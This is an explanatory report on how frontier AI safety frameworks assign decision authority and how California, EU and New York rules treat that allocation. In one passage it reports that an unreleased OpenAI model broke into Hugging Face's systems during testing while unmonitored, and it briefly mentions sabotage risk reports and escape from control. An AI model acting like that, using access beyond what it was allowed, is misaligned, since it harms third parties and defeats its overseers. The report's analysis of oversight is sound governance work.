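# Who Decides Under Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, and Who Answers When They Are Breached

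## Safety frameworks and the decisions they govern

A frontier safety framework is a document setting out how an AI developer will find and manage severe risks from its most capable models. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses a scale of tens of billions of dollars and notes that developers share no standard figure. Most frameworks cover help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control or greatly speed up AI research. Companies usually handle more ordinary harms under other policies.

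AI companies write their own safety frameworks. At first no law required them to, and even now the law leaves much of the content to the company. A framework therefore amounts to a set of promises about how the company will make certain decisions, so it matters a great deal who inside the company has the authority to make those decisions.

### From test to release

Most frameworks follow roughly the same sequence. The company tests a model for dangerous capabilities and compares the results with a threshold, the level of capability at which the framework calls for stronger protections or further review. If the model has reached the threshold, the company applies safeguards, such as filters against misuse, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy). It then judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after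 safeguards. Finally, it makes the release decision, which covers deployment both inside and outside the company.

OpenAI went through the first steps of this chain in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. Under its main framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path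 to Astra* reported that further evaluations had shown that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It was the first model the company had placed at that level.

These steps all require judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more capability in the same model. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. Somebody has to weigh the evidence and decide how to act on the remaining uncertainty. With Astra, OpenAI acted on that uncertainty before it had determined whether the model had reached a threshold.

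Anthropic met a similar difficulty in February 2026 and resolved it differently. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had earlier promised to do for models this capable. Both companies' responses are defensible, but they show that two companies with uncertain test results can reach opposite formal findings, and that the finding depends on who makes it and how they treat uncertainty.

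Residual risk leaves still more room for judgment, because the company must first choose what to compare it with. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. A developer can compare the risk with a fixed historical standard, which is consistent but may hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Or it can count only the marginal risk, the amount its model adds to the risk that already exists. This adapts to circumstances but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", a gradual rise in the risk that everyone accepts. The same model with the same test results could fail under the first approach and pass under the second, so whoever chooses the baseline may in effect decide whether the model is released.

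The chain of authority has to start well before a public launch. Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable in a given use. It now extends its reviews of these to large-scale internal use of models that are advanced enough at AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). At OpenAI, an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, when a person whose authority began only at launch could not have prevented it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

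### From voluntary promise to legal duty

METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the general idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic then published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19 of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below those thresholds.

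The signatories of the Seoul commitments also promised to develop and keep reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". This wording does not require a company to give any one person the final say or, taken alone, to publish who holds which role. But the next paragraph promises public transparency about everything before it, including assigned roles, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. It is hard to see how disclosing the title of the person who approves a release could do either. On a fair reading, a signatory that publishes a framework without saying who decides has not fully kept its Seoul commitments.

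The French deadline had a partial effect. METR's first survey of such policies, in August 2024, covered three. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published one. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, are not on the list. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks but conditions for halting a deployment in only nine. However, it counted any stated intention to set up oversight as an accountability provision, so a company could qualify without identifying a decision-maker.

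The Seoul commitments had no legal force. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that regulation would have to accompany them. California was the first American state to act. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, or the TFAIA in some company documents) took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter also calls for a framework. Both regimes touch on responsibility inside the company.

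### The people and bodies involved

The chief executive officer (CEO) runs the company and normally holds any authority that the board of directors has not kept or given to someone else. An officer here means a senior member of staff with a defined responsibility. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for implementing the company's framework.

The board appoints the CEO and can dismiss them. Company law makes the board ultimately responsible for how others run the business, but directors meet only periodically and seldom take operational decisions. Boards often assign a subject to a committee of a few directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. Committees with similar names may have very different powers, from stopping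 a launch to only requesting documents.

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also commit them to a stated public benefit. Their directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. This structure gives directors a reason, and some legal room, to put safety ahead of revenue, but it does not determine who approves a particular model.

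A delegate is a person who receives authority from whoever holds it. Delegation is ordinary in large companies, and a CEO could not make every decision well alone. But it makes a framework harder to interpret, because the published text may assign a decision to the CEO when someone two levels down will review the evidence and decide. The CEO generally remains answerable, but unless the company records the delegation, an outsider cannot learn who made the judgment.

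A single brand may also cover several legal entities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California statute and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU Code. The Irish company's own directors oversee risk for EU purposes.

### Deciding, advising and overseeing

A decision right is the authority to make a decision that binds the company. Advice and oversight are different powers, although companies often describe all three in similar language. Suppose a testing team believes a new model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons, but the head of product disagrees and wants to launch it. Anyone who can stop the launch by saying no holds a decision right, while anyone whose objection can be overridden is an adviser, however senior. An overseer checks whether the decision-makers did their job, often after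 the event, and can ask questions, demand changes or replace people.

An overseer that can reverse a decision is partly a decision-maker. A board with that power could stop the Monday launch, but only if it learned of the dispute before Monday and chose to act. Otherwise, management would still make the decision.

At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends, the company's leadership approves or rejects, and the SSC oversees. At Anthropic, the CEO and the RSO decide, and the board is normally told afterwards. These roles apply only to release decisions, and the same body can have different powers over other questions. According to the text that METR reproduces from OpenAI's framework, the SAG itself approves the company's threat models, which are its accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that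 elects directors, decides some questions, advises on others and oversees others. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company needs the trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers, the board consults the trust before changing the policy, and staff brief it regularly on models and their risks.

The frameworks' vocabulary can mislead, "review" most of all. Anthropic uses the word for colleagues' comments on a draft risk assessment, which are advice; for outside organisations' published commentary, which is closer to oversight; and for the "final review and approval" by the CEO and the RSO, which is the decision itself.

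### The documents of the seven companies

The table gives the main published framework of each company, together with the separate legal documents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Company | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (legal compliance) | Published shortly before January 1, 2026 |
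| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025; rewrite announced August 18, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (legal compliance) | May 28, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
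| xAI | Risk Management Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |

The last four rows, for Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta, may be out of date. They come from a list METR compiled just before SB 53 took effect, and such lists age quickly. The same list has Anthropic at version 2.2, which is five versions behind. Anyone relying on one of these four documents should check the company's website for a later version. Microsoft's framework has the same name as OpenAI's legal document, but the two are otherwise unrelated.

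In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main safety framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, it was still applying the existing thresholds to Astra.

Whether a company kept its commitments depends on the version of its framework in force when it made the decision. Anthropic published five versions between late February and early July 2026. The LTBT gained the power to approve external reviewers only with the April 29 version, so choosing a reviewer without its approval would have breached the policy in May but not in March.

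### Why two companies keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each maintain a voluntary framework and a separate document for legal compliance, and they give similar reasons for doing so. The law sets a minimum and has its own definitions, while the companies want a document that they can revise as their views change and that can go further than the law. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said its new compliance document applies the parts relevant to specific legal obligations. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic described its voluntary policy as a statement of what best practice should be, even where that differs from what regulators require.

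The companies' legal compliance documents differ in scope from their own safety policies. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence, which is not among the four capability thresholds in its current Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's compliance document covers harmful manipulation, while its Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks. The compliance documents also apply to models that the statutes define partly by the computing power used to train them, and neither company wants its own policy to depend on that definition.

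The split between legal and voluntary documents could also limit what a regulator can enforce, though neither company mentions this when explaining the split. SB 53 obliges a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the statute, but a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may fall outside that duty. How far the split limits enforcement is uncertain, because the two sets of documents are not fully separate. OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for further detail on who governs deployment. A regulator who wants to know who approves a release at OpenAI must therefore consult the voluntary document, which the company is now rewriting.

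## How to trace a decision, and the minimum the law requires

Readers usually have to piece together who decides under a framework from several passages, and sometimes from more than one document. Asking the same questions of every company makes the answers comparable and shows where a framework is missing one.

### Seven decisions and six questions

The procedure starts with decisions rather than people, because the same committee may decide one matter and only advise on another. Seven decisions matter most.

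| Decision | What someone has to settle |
|---|---|
| A threshold is reached | Whether the evidence means that the model has, or may have, the dangerous capability |
| Safeguards suffice | Whether the residual risk is acceptable |
| Release outside the company | Whether customers or the public get the model, and on what terms |
| Use inside the company | Whether staff may work with the model before a release, or without one |
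| A pause | Whether to halt training, internal use or a release already under way |
| An exception | Whether to go ahead although the company has not met one of the framework's requirements |
| A change to the framework | Whether to alter the requirement itself |

Decisions to grant exceptions or change the framework can undo all the others, but readers tend to look only for the release decision. Suppose a CEO may not release a model past a certain threshold without stronger safeguards, but may approve a new version of the framework without anyone else's agreement. The CEO can then drop the requirement and release the model the next day without breaching the framework. A company may also state who approves a release but not who can pause or withdraw one. If nobody clearly holds that power, the model is likely to stay in use.

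For each decision, the reader asks six questions: who proposes it, who decides, who may delegate the decision, who can overrule it, what someone must write down, and whom the company must tell. The right to propose matters because a pause may never be considered if no safety researcher can put it before the decision-maker. The power to overrule may be limited, so that a board that can stop a launch may not be able to order one that management has refused.

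Where a framework does not specify who makes a decision, the entry should be blank. The CEO probably makes it in practice, but the company has not committed to that and could reassign the decision without amending the framework.

### Four grades of explicitness

Answers to the question of who decides fall into four grades. The phrases illustrating them come from 2025 versions of the frameworks, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management.

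A framework is most definite about who decides when it names a post. Anthropic's policy sent decisions to "the CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, who will make the ultimate determination". An outsider can find out who held those posts on a given day, and a worried employee knows whom to persuade.

A named body is a committee, council or board that the framework identifies by its title. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, "the board (or the risk management committee)" makes the final decision, which leaves unclear which of the two decides. The members of a body share the responsibility, so an outsider also needs to know who they are and how they decide.

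A framework names a class of people when it uses a description that fits several people, such as "senior leadership". OpenAI's framework made "Leadership" responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risk. A reader can tell that management decides, but not whether the CEO decides alone, a group of executives decides together, or one executive decides for the rest.

The lowest grade applies when the text doesn't mention a decider or uses a phrase that almost any committee could satisfy, such as Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function". That function could sit anywhere from a working group to the board, while "leadership" at least indicates a level of the company.

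Each grade applies to one decision rather than a whole company, because a framework can name the post that decides on releases without naming one for exceptions. If a framework allows a decision to be delegated, the grade also needs a note, since the actual decider may be unnamed.

The grades measure only how easily an outsider can identify who decides. A named CEO with a launch date to meet may judge biological risk less well than an unnamed panel of experts.

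### A test scenario

Working through a hard case tests a framework better than reading its general statements. Suppose a company has finished training a new model, and its tests cannot rule out that the model crosses the biological-weapons threshold. Safety staff want to delay the release for more testing, but the product team wants to release the model in two weeks.

The uncertain result matters because somebody has to decide whether "cannot rule out" counts as crossing the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic treated that kind of doubt differently with Astra and Claude Opus 4.6, so a framework that doesn't answer the question leaves a lot undecided. The disagreement between the teams shows whether the safety staff have the right to decide or only advise. The deadline tests the overseers, because a board committee that meets quarterly may not hear of the dispute until after the launch. Employees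 may also be using the model already, in which case someone has made, or skipped, a decision about internal use.

A framework passes this test if it provides for the CEO to hear both sides, record the reasons and tell the board before release. An outsider can then follow the decision, even if the CEO sides with the product team. If the framework sets out no such procedure, the safety staff may still get their delay, but only if the right executive happens to agree with them.

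### California: describe the governance, then follow the description

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires little on these questions. Each large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

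Two of the ten items concern decision-making directly. The company must describe how it checks its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it heavily in-house. It must also describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

Neither item expressly requires the company to name anyone. A developer could write that a senior committee reviews the evidence before each deployment and that auditors check that it does. That would plausibly satisfy both items without identifying the committee. The ten subjects cover thresholds, mitigations, deployment, extensive internal use and updates to the framework, but none expressly deals with exceptions or pauses, which are also among the seven decisions. A company might discuss pauses when it describes how it responds to critical safety incidents, but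 the product team's two-week deadline is not an incident.

The statute works mainly by requiring a company to comply with whatever it has published. If a framework says the chief scientist must approve every release, and the head of product approves one instead, the company has failed to follow its framework and risks a civil penalty, even if the model proves harmless. If it later announces that it followed the framework, it may also violate a separate ban on materially false statements about compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Had the framework given the decision to "leadership", the head of product's approval would not have breached it. Each developer therefore chooses how precise its obligation will be. Even then, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

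A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define "material", so a company could argue that the duty does not apply when it replaces one decision-maker with another. A sensible reading would count that change as material, at least when the new decision-maker has a stronger commercial interest in the release.

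### The EU Code: four responsibilities

The EU Code is much more detailed about who does what. In Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), signatories promise to define clear responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. Systemic risk is the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Code divides the work into four responsibilities and describes an allocation that is presumed sufficient.

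| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it under the presumed allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the business that creates the risk, such as a head of research or head of product |
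| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, which includes conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run that business, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Advising the board, or another independent body, on whether the arrangements are adequate | A suitable person or committee, such as a chief audit executive, with support from internal audit and outside reviewers as appropriate |

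A company may choose another structure that suits its size and complexity, and the Code sets lighter terms for smaller companies on every role except ownership. But most large developers have good reason to adopt the presumed allocation or something close to it.

In the test scenario, this arrangement would identify everyone involved but would not settle the dispute. The executive who owns the risk may be the head of product, whose team wants to release in two weeks. The chief risk officer conducts the assessment and must be independent of the product business, but Commitment 8 does not give that officer a veto. The board committee oversees the process, but the commitment does not require anyone to tell it about a particular release beforehand. However, the Code lists openness to challenge as one sign of a healthy risk culture, so the safety staff should at least be heard.

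It makes sense to have business executives own the risk, because they control the product and ownership prevents them from treating safety as another department's job. This arrangement works only if someone above both the head of product and the chief risk officer resolves their disagreements. Commitment 8 does not identify that person, so a company has to name one itself.

The public may also see less of the allocation of responsibility than the regulator does. Signatories give their framework to the European Commission's AI Office, but the Code requires them to publish only a summarised version, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

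Providers do not have to sign the Code of Practice. A provider that declines can try to prove compliance in some other way, but it gives up the lighter administrative burden and greater legal certainty that come with signing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties that Article 55(1) of the AI Act places on providers of the most advanced models: to evaluate them, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to keep the models secure. None of these expressly requires providers to allocate responsibility.

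### New York: the requirement that lawmakers removed

New York came close to requiring companies to designate a responsible person. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, or RAISE Act, would have made large developers "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Developers would also have had to write their requirements precisely enough for a third party to check whether they had followed them. Each year, an outside auditor would have assessed whether the designated people had real power. The version that went to the governor still included the duty to designate them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

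Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It omits the audit and the duty to designate senior personnel. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that lawmakers instead copied California's framework requirements, including the item on internal governance.

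The two states' wording still differs slightly. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A regulator could argue that describing in detail how a developer handles a deployment decision means disclosing who makes it. That argument might fail in court, but New York's regulator may not need it. Cooley notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power under the act and may consider additional publication requirements, a power that California's agency lacks.

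Developers in New York will also have to give the department the names of three points of contact for official inquiries. The act does not require these people to have had any part in the decisions they are asked about.

The lost requirement would not have settled who decides either, because a senior person responsible for compliance may have no authority to stop a launch. In the test scenario, though, an investigator would have had one senior person to ask whether the company had followed its framework, and that person would have had a personal reason to find out before the release.

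### METR's model framework

A company that wants to go beyond the legal minimum can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template. It is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer that wants to meet the EU Code and, in the November version, SB 53 as well. One of its eight parts is entirely about responsibility. It allocates oversight, ownership, support and assurance across the organisation, and adds commitments on resources, risk culture and readiness for serious incidents. Other parts cover how to keep records, publish summaries and revise the framework, with a log of changes. A developer that filled in these parts with real posts would answer many of the six questions in one document.

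METR says that it does not consider the draft state-of-the-art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels, and that the contents are not what it would recommend if no regulation required them.

The draft also shows how a thorough allocation of roles can still leave a decision unassigned. In the August 2025 version, the summary of the decision process allows development, release or use to go ahead "only when corresponding risk is deemed acceptable". The sentence does not identify who makes that judgment. Anyone who borrows the template should add the job title of the person who decides, and that of a second person who can reverse the decision.

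### How twelve published frameworks scored

Published frameworks are much less complete. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100%, gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, and marked down discretionary wording. One of the four equally weighted groups of criteria, risk governance, covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. One researcher first scored that group, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

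| Company | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 18% |

Differences of a few points mean little. The study's discussion gives governance scores of 39% for OpenAI and 19% for xAI, slightly higher than the figures in its tables. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 38%, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

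A framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve would score 75% on governance, while the median score is 20%. This is the widest gap for any group of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices such as risk committees and internal audit from older industries but mostly have not, whereas good methods for measuring the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. If they are right, a company could write a better governance section without new research and has little excuse for a vague one.

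Despite the low scores, most frameworks do address the release decision. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75%. Most lacked a structure around that decision. Nine scored zero for an executive risk officer, seven scored zero for internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for a board committee that oversees risk. Even at Anthropic, which had the highest governance score, the researchers could not tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer made risk decisions or checked other people's.

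The study found that most companies used discretionary phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and that it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. xAI also loosened its wording between February and August 2025, replacing "would" with "may" in several commitments and changing a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "may notify". Such wording can matter as much as the decider's title because, in the test scenario, a named officer who "may consider" a delay has no duty to order one.

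Other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from those who decide to take it, so that commercial pressure does not override the assessment. Most of the twelve companies had not documented such a separation. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

The scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a polished framework outscores a careful one with a thin framework. They also combine matters that anyone tracing a decision has to keep separate. For example, Meta scored 75% on its rules for going ahead with a model but 15% for governance, which includes zeros and low marks on audit and risk culture.

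Companies have since replaced at least two of the twelve texts. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3 replaced it in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The policy reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind has moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, and OpenAI's score may soon be out of date too, once its rewrite appears. The study also left out the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53, so Anthropic's score of 49% covers neither its current policy nor the text that California law most clearly obliges it to follow.

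## Anthropic: the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together

Anthropic gives most of the important decisions to its CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). It still listed version 3.4 of its policy as the latest on December 2.

### From draft to approval

The procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on the Risk Report, the company's periodic public account of its models' risks and its reasons for going ahead. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and comments then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to approve any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

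After approving the report, the two officers promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), along with their decision and the internal comments. Including the comments is a good rule because it lets directors see when the officers have overridden their staff.

The board and the LTBT must approve the report themselves if marginal risk, relative to other companies' models, plays a "major role" in the case for going ahead. The policy does not specify who judges whether it does. Since the RSO makes judgment calls about interpreting the policy, the RSO can probably decide whether the RSO's own decision needs the board's approval.

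| Decision | Who makes it under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| A threshold is reached | No post named ("we determine"), though the CEO and RSO approve the Risk Report that gives the conclusion |
| Safeguards suffice | The CEO and RSO, when they approve a Risk Report |
| Release outside the company | The CEO and RSO for plans that depend on a Risk Report; the RSO for other "relevant" decisions |
| Use inside the company | As for outside release |
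| A pause | The CEO and RSO if it arises from a Risk Report; otherwise blank |
| An exception | Blank, though the RSO interprets the policy |
| A change to the framework | The board, after consulting the LTBT, on a proposal from the CEO and RSO |

The policy makes no provision for either officer to delegate.

### The RSO's six duties

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO and notes that there may be others. The RSO proposes updates to the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The RSO also handles reports of possible noncompliance, decides how the policy applies in doubtful cases, and oversees implementation, including whether the work has enough resources.

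The RSO's duty to review contracts is weaker than the powers to approve decisions and interpret the policy, which are real decision rights. If the sales team promised a large customer early access to an untested model, the RSO would review the contract, but the policy does not expressly let the RSO block it.

Under version 3.4, the RSO both makes risk decisions and checks other people's. Stelling and colleagues had found version 2.2 unclear on this point. Having one officer do both helps an employee who needs a quick answer, but the person who approved a release may later have to decide whether that release broke the policy. Anthropic partly addresses this by sending complaints about the RSO's own conduct to at least one board member.

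### Who holds the post

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint an RSO, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post for the first year. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer, would take over. Version 3.4 of the policy does not name the RSO, so readers cannot use it to confirm that Kaplan still has the job.

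The policy does not require the RSO to be independent of the business. It has no rules on who appoints or dismisses the RSO, how the company pays them, or what other job they may hold. An RSO who is also chief science officer would help lead the research that produces the models. Under the EU Code's presumed allocation, that person would own the risk, and a different executive would monitor it.

A co-founder in the post also has unusually close ties to the CEO. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in preparation for selling shares to the public, a company belonging to the seven co-founders, including CEO Dario Amodei, would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A co-founder is probably harder for a CEO to push aside than a hired compliance officer would be, but also has a great deal invested in the company's success.

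### Disagreements and releases between reports

The policy has no rule for disagreements between the CEO and the RSO. Since they make the determination together, the natural reading is that both must agree, so either can stop a release. The RSO's separate duty to approve deployment decisions supports that reading. However, the policy does not prevent the CEO from replacing an RSO who refuses, or require either of them to tell the board that they disagreed. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence that requires both approvals and sends any disagreement to the board.

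A more common problem is timing, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. If it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

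These duties require publication but not the rest of the Risk Report procedure, so staff need not get a chance to criticise the analysis and nobody has to send it to the board. Only the RSO's approval clearly still applies, and only to "relevant" decisions, a word the policy does not define. Read literally, the policy would let the RSO alone approve a release that would have needed both officers' approval had it been part of a Risk Report. The policy does not require the CEO to take part in a major launch, though the CEO surely does.

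When Anthropic uses a model internally, its next Risk Report must explain how the company made its decisions in the meantime and whether they still look reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes a review process before internal deployment that the company's policy does not require. Anthropic can change this process without the board's approval, provided it reports noteworthy changes later.

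### The test scenario

In the test scenario, no clear rule would support Anthropic's safety staff. The policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns models that significantly help people who have basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections, such as misuse filters and access controls. The higher one concerns novel weapons that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those for the lower one. Neither plan requires a delay while test results remain uncertain.

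The staff would therefore have to persuade the RSO. With two weeks until launch, the decision would probably fall between Risk Reports, so the RSO might hear their objections informally or not at all. If the RSO refused approval, the release should stop, unless the CEO disputed the refusal. If the RSO approved it, the board might learn of the disagreement only afterwards, if at all.

The staff would be in a better position if the launch coincided with a Risk Report, because their objections would then go to both officers, and later to the board and the LTBT.

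### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Earlier versions gave the two officers less discretion. According to GovAI, version 1.0 set required safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough from the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place.

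Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In the test scenario, safety staff could have pointed to the inconclusive results and argued that nobody had made that case. Under version 3.4, Anthropic need only discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry.

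Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future models. It therefore separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

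Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. One applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic admits that it often will not have enough information to tell whether these conditions apply.

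The most direct criticism came from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who said version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that the company's separate legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced a long reply from Amodei and summarised it as arguing that both documents are necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively from the frontier.

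An Anthropic employee made a different defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of personal views published on the day of the rewrite. The employee noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

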